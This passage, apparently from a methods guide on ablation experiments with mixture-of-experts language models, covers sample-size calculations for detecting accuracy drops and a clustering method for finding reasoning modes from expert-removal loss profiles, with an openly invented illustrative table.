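If the kinds of reasoning differ only in difficulty, planning scores fall most whichever group of experts the team removes. The groups also rank in the same order of damage on every test, with removal of the arithmetic group always lowering scores more than removal of the deduction group. There is therefore no crossover, even though a researcher who removed only the deduction group would see planning lose 17 points and deduction only 5.

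### How many problems

To detect a fall in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number of problems in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real fall four times out of five. For a fall from 80% to 70%,

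$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.10^2} \approx 290.$$

With 25 problems, as in the MATH-500 test on Command A+, the chance of detecting this fall would be only about one in eight.

The formula assumes that each condition uses different problems. Giving the intact and damaged models the same problems usually reduces the number needed, because most answers stay the same. If a removal changes 12% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 110 problems are enough. Showing that a removal is selective is harder, because it requires comparing the loss on one kind of problem with the loss on another. If deduction falls from 80% to 70% and arithmetic stays at 80%, showing that the two losses differ takes about 540 problems of each kind without shared problems. Weak crossovers, like those of mixed bundles, require even more. Distinguishing a score of 75%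 from one of 70% takes about 1,250 problems per condition.

These problems must differ in more than their numbers. Ten copies of the depot story with new van numbers provide much less information than ten different stories, because a model that fails on one copy will probably fail on the others.

### Finding kinds of reasoning without naming them first

The design so far can only test categories that people chose in advance. A model might divide its work in some other way, and grouping problems by which experts the model needs to solve them could reveal it. The team would remove many different groups of experts, one group at a time, and record how much each removal raises the loss on the correct answer to each problem. A clustering program would then group problems with similar patterns of loss increases, without using labels such as "deduction" or "arithmetic".

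The table gives invented profiles for four problems, in nats.

| Problem | Group 1 removed | Group 2 removed | Group 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction from eight premises | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sum of eight numbers | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deduction from one premise | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Subtraction of two numbers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The profiles of the long deduction and the long sum correlate at 0.97, while those of the long and short deductions correlate at about −0.5. The program would therefore put the long problems in one cluster and the short ones in another. Each cluster would contain both deduction and arithmetic, so the division in this model would be between keeping track of many items and taking a single step. Someone who compared only the average losses on deduction and arithmetic would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the model has no reasoning modes.

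Removing each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts separately and scoring 870 problems each time would take more than five million runs. It would also miss experts with backups, because other experts would compensate for their removal. Removing about a thousand random groups of experts would take fewer runs and would disable some experts together with their backups.

Clustering programs return clusters even when the data are noise, so the team should repeat the analysis with a different set of removals and keep only the clusters that reappear. They should first subtract each group's average damage, or a few very destructive groups could make all the problems look alike. They should also check whether the clusters simply follow problem length, number of digits or wording. If a cluster passes these checks, any name for it is still a hypothesis, which the team can test with new problems. For example,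 if they think a cluster contains problems that require keeping track of many items, they can write more problems of that kind on unrelated subjects and predict, before the test, which removals will damage performance on them.
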